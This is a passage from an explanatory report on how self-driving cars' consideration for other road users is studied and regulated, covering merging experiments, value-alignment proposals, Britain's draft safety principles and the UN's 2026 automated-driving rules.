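| Perception | How aggressive or predictable the other car seemed |
| Effort | The driver's workload |
| Ability | Whether the merge succeeded |

The other car used a well-known control method that predicts how people will respond to its movements. Pairs of human drivers served as the baseline. Scarì and colleagues conclude that measuring all four domains can reveal important differences in drivers' experience that technical performance measures don't capture.

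Their review of earlier work found that such methods have had little testing with people. The study that introduced the control method they tested had eight participants, who saw the road from above. In one of the most thorough later studies, 24 participants each met the automated car only three times. Many other experiments used "automated" cars that followed a fixed program and couldn't react to anyone. The four-domain framework would improve on this, but the measures in the merging study describe how an encounter felt and ended, so researchers would still need to vary the stakes to find out what made the car yield.

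Dong and colleagues searched four databases for research on socially compliant driving, interviewed experts and drew up a general framework for developing vehicles that drive this way. They then surveyed researchers, technicians, policymakers and other professionals around the world, whose answers supported the framework's importance. This is evidence that specialists consider the subject important, but their approval can't validate a particular score. Dong and colleagues also found little research on how driving norms and unspoken communication differ between cultures, both of which affect what counts as considerate.

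*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find out what other road users care about. Developers start with a rough guess, simulate encounters in which people's goals conflict, discuss those scenes with the people affected, then revise the guess and repeat the process. For example, a car may pass a cyclist at a distance that is legal but that the cyclist finds too close. Showing cyclists the scene with different lighting and road surfaces might reveal that spray and noise bother them as well as the distance.

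The proposal has not been field-tested, but it addresses a gap in the fitted angle, since analysts usually decide for themselves what belongs in the reward to other. Rakow and colleagues also ask how often a vehicle may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned and suggest, among other options, setting a required frequency. For yielding, a developer might require a car to give way in at least 80 percent of safe encounters where the other driver would save more than twice what the passenger loses.

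### What official rules require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). Three of them bear directly on how a vehicle treats other people:

- Principle 5 requires predictable behaviour that other road users understand, with clear signals.
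- Principle 6 includes minimising risk to occupants and other road users, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.
- Principle 7 requires safe interaction with all road users. It includes "being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people".

The draft doesn't define "considerate" or give a way to measure it. The list of people is not exhaustive, but it focuses on those most at risk in a collision. A driver who has waited two minutes to turn across traffic is mostly losing time, and a car that never opened a gap for such drivers could probably still satisfy all three principles.

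The British government rejected a numerical safety target, partly because early deployments will be too small to show statistically whether vehicles meet one. It chose to base the principles on behaviours that assessors can test before authorising a vehicle. British agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. This approach suits a test that uses preselected encounters, and *Automated vehicles* allows evidence from simulation, tracks and real roads.

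Under Principle 10, a company that compares its vehicles with human drivers should use data from comparable places and circumstances, and from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This matters for cooperation as well as safety, because a comparison group full of distracted drivers would make a vehicle look more cooperative than it is.

The principles are not yet final. According to BIBA (2026), a trade body for insurance brokers, the consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to lay the statement before Parliament in 2027.

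The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved global rules for automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. They include a draft regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A notification from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth do. It requires, "as a general concept", safety at least equivalent to that of "a competent and careful human driver".

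The requirement closest to consideration for other people's time is a rule against unreasonable disruption to traffic flow. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, lists it among the draft's requirements for driving behaviour. In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance on how to interpret the rule (*ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026, archived by GlobalAutoRegs). The proposal would allow normal interactions such as joining from an on-ramp or waiting at an unprotected turn, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. The difficult question is how much a merging car may slow others down.

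The rules do not set that amount. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a parallel UN draft for countries with other approval systems and finds no quantitative performance requirements in it. Manufacturers instead prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let them show that a vehicle matches a competent and careful driver either by using a model of such a driver or by assessing behaviours.

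An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping has a similar gap. It requires the vehicle to move steadily within its lane to avoid confusing other road users, but *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) notes that the regulation provides no strict metric for this. China has presented a more detailed method for testing compliance with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* lists 12 driving tasks, some involving interaction, and 398 evaluation criteria. This kind of test can show whether a car yields when the law requires it. But slowing down for a driver who has no right of way is usually voluntary, so a car that never does it could still get full marks.

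A manufacturer could include a test with varied stakes in its safety case under the UN rules, although they don't appear to require one. The details of the rules may still change, and a UN working group plans to discuss interactions with other road users in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the agenda listed by GlobalAutoRegs.
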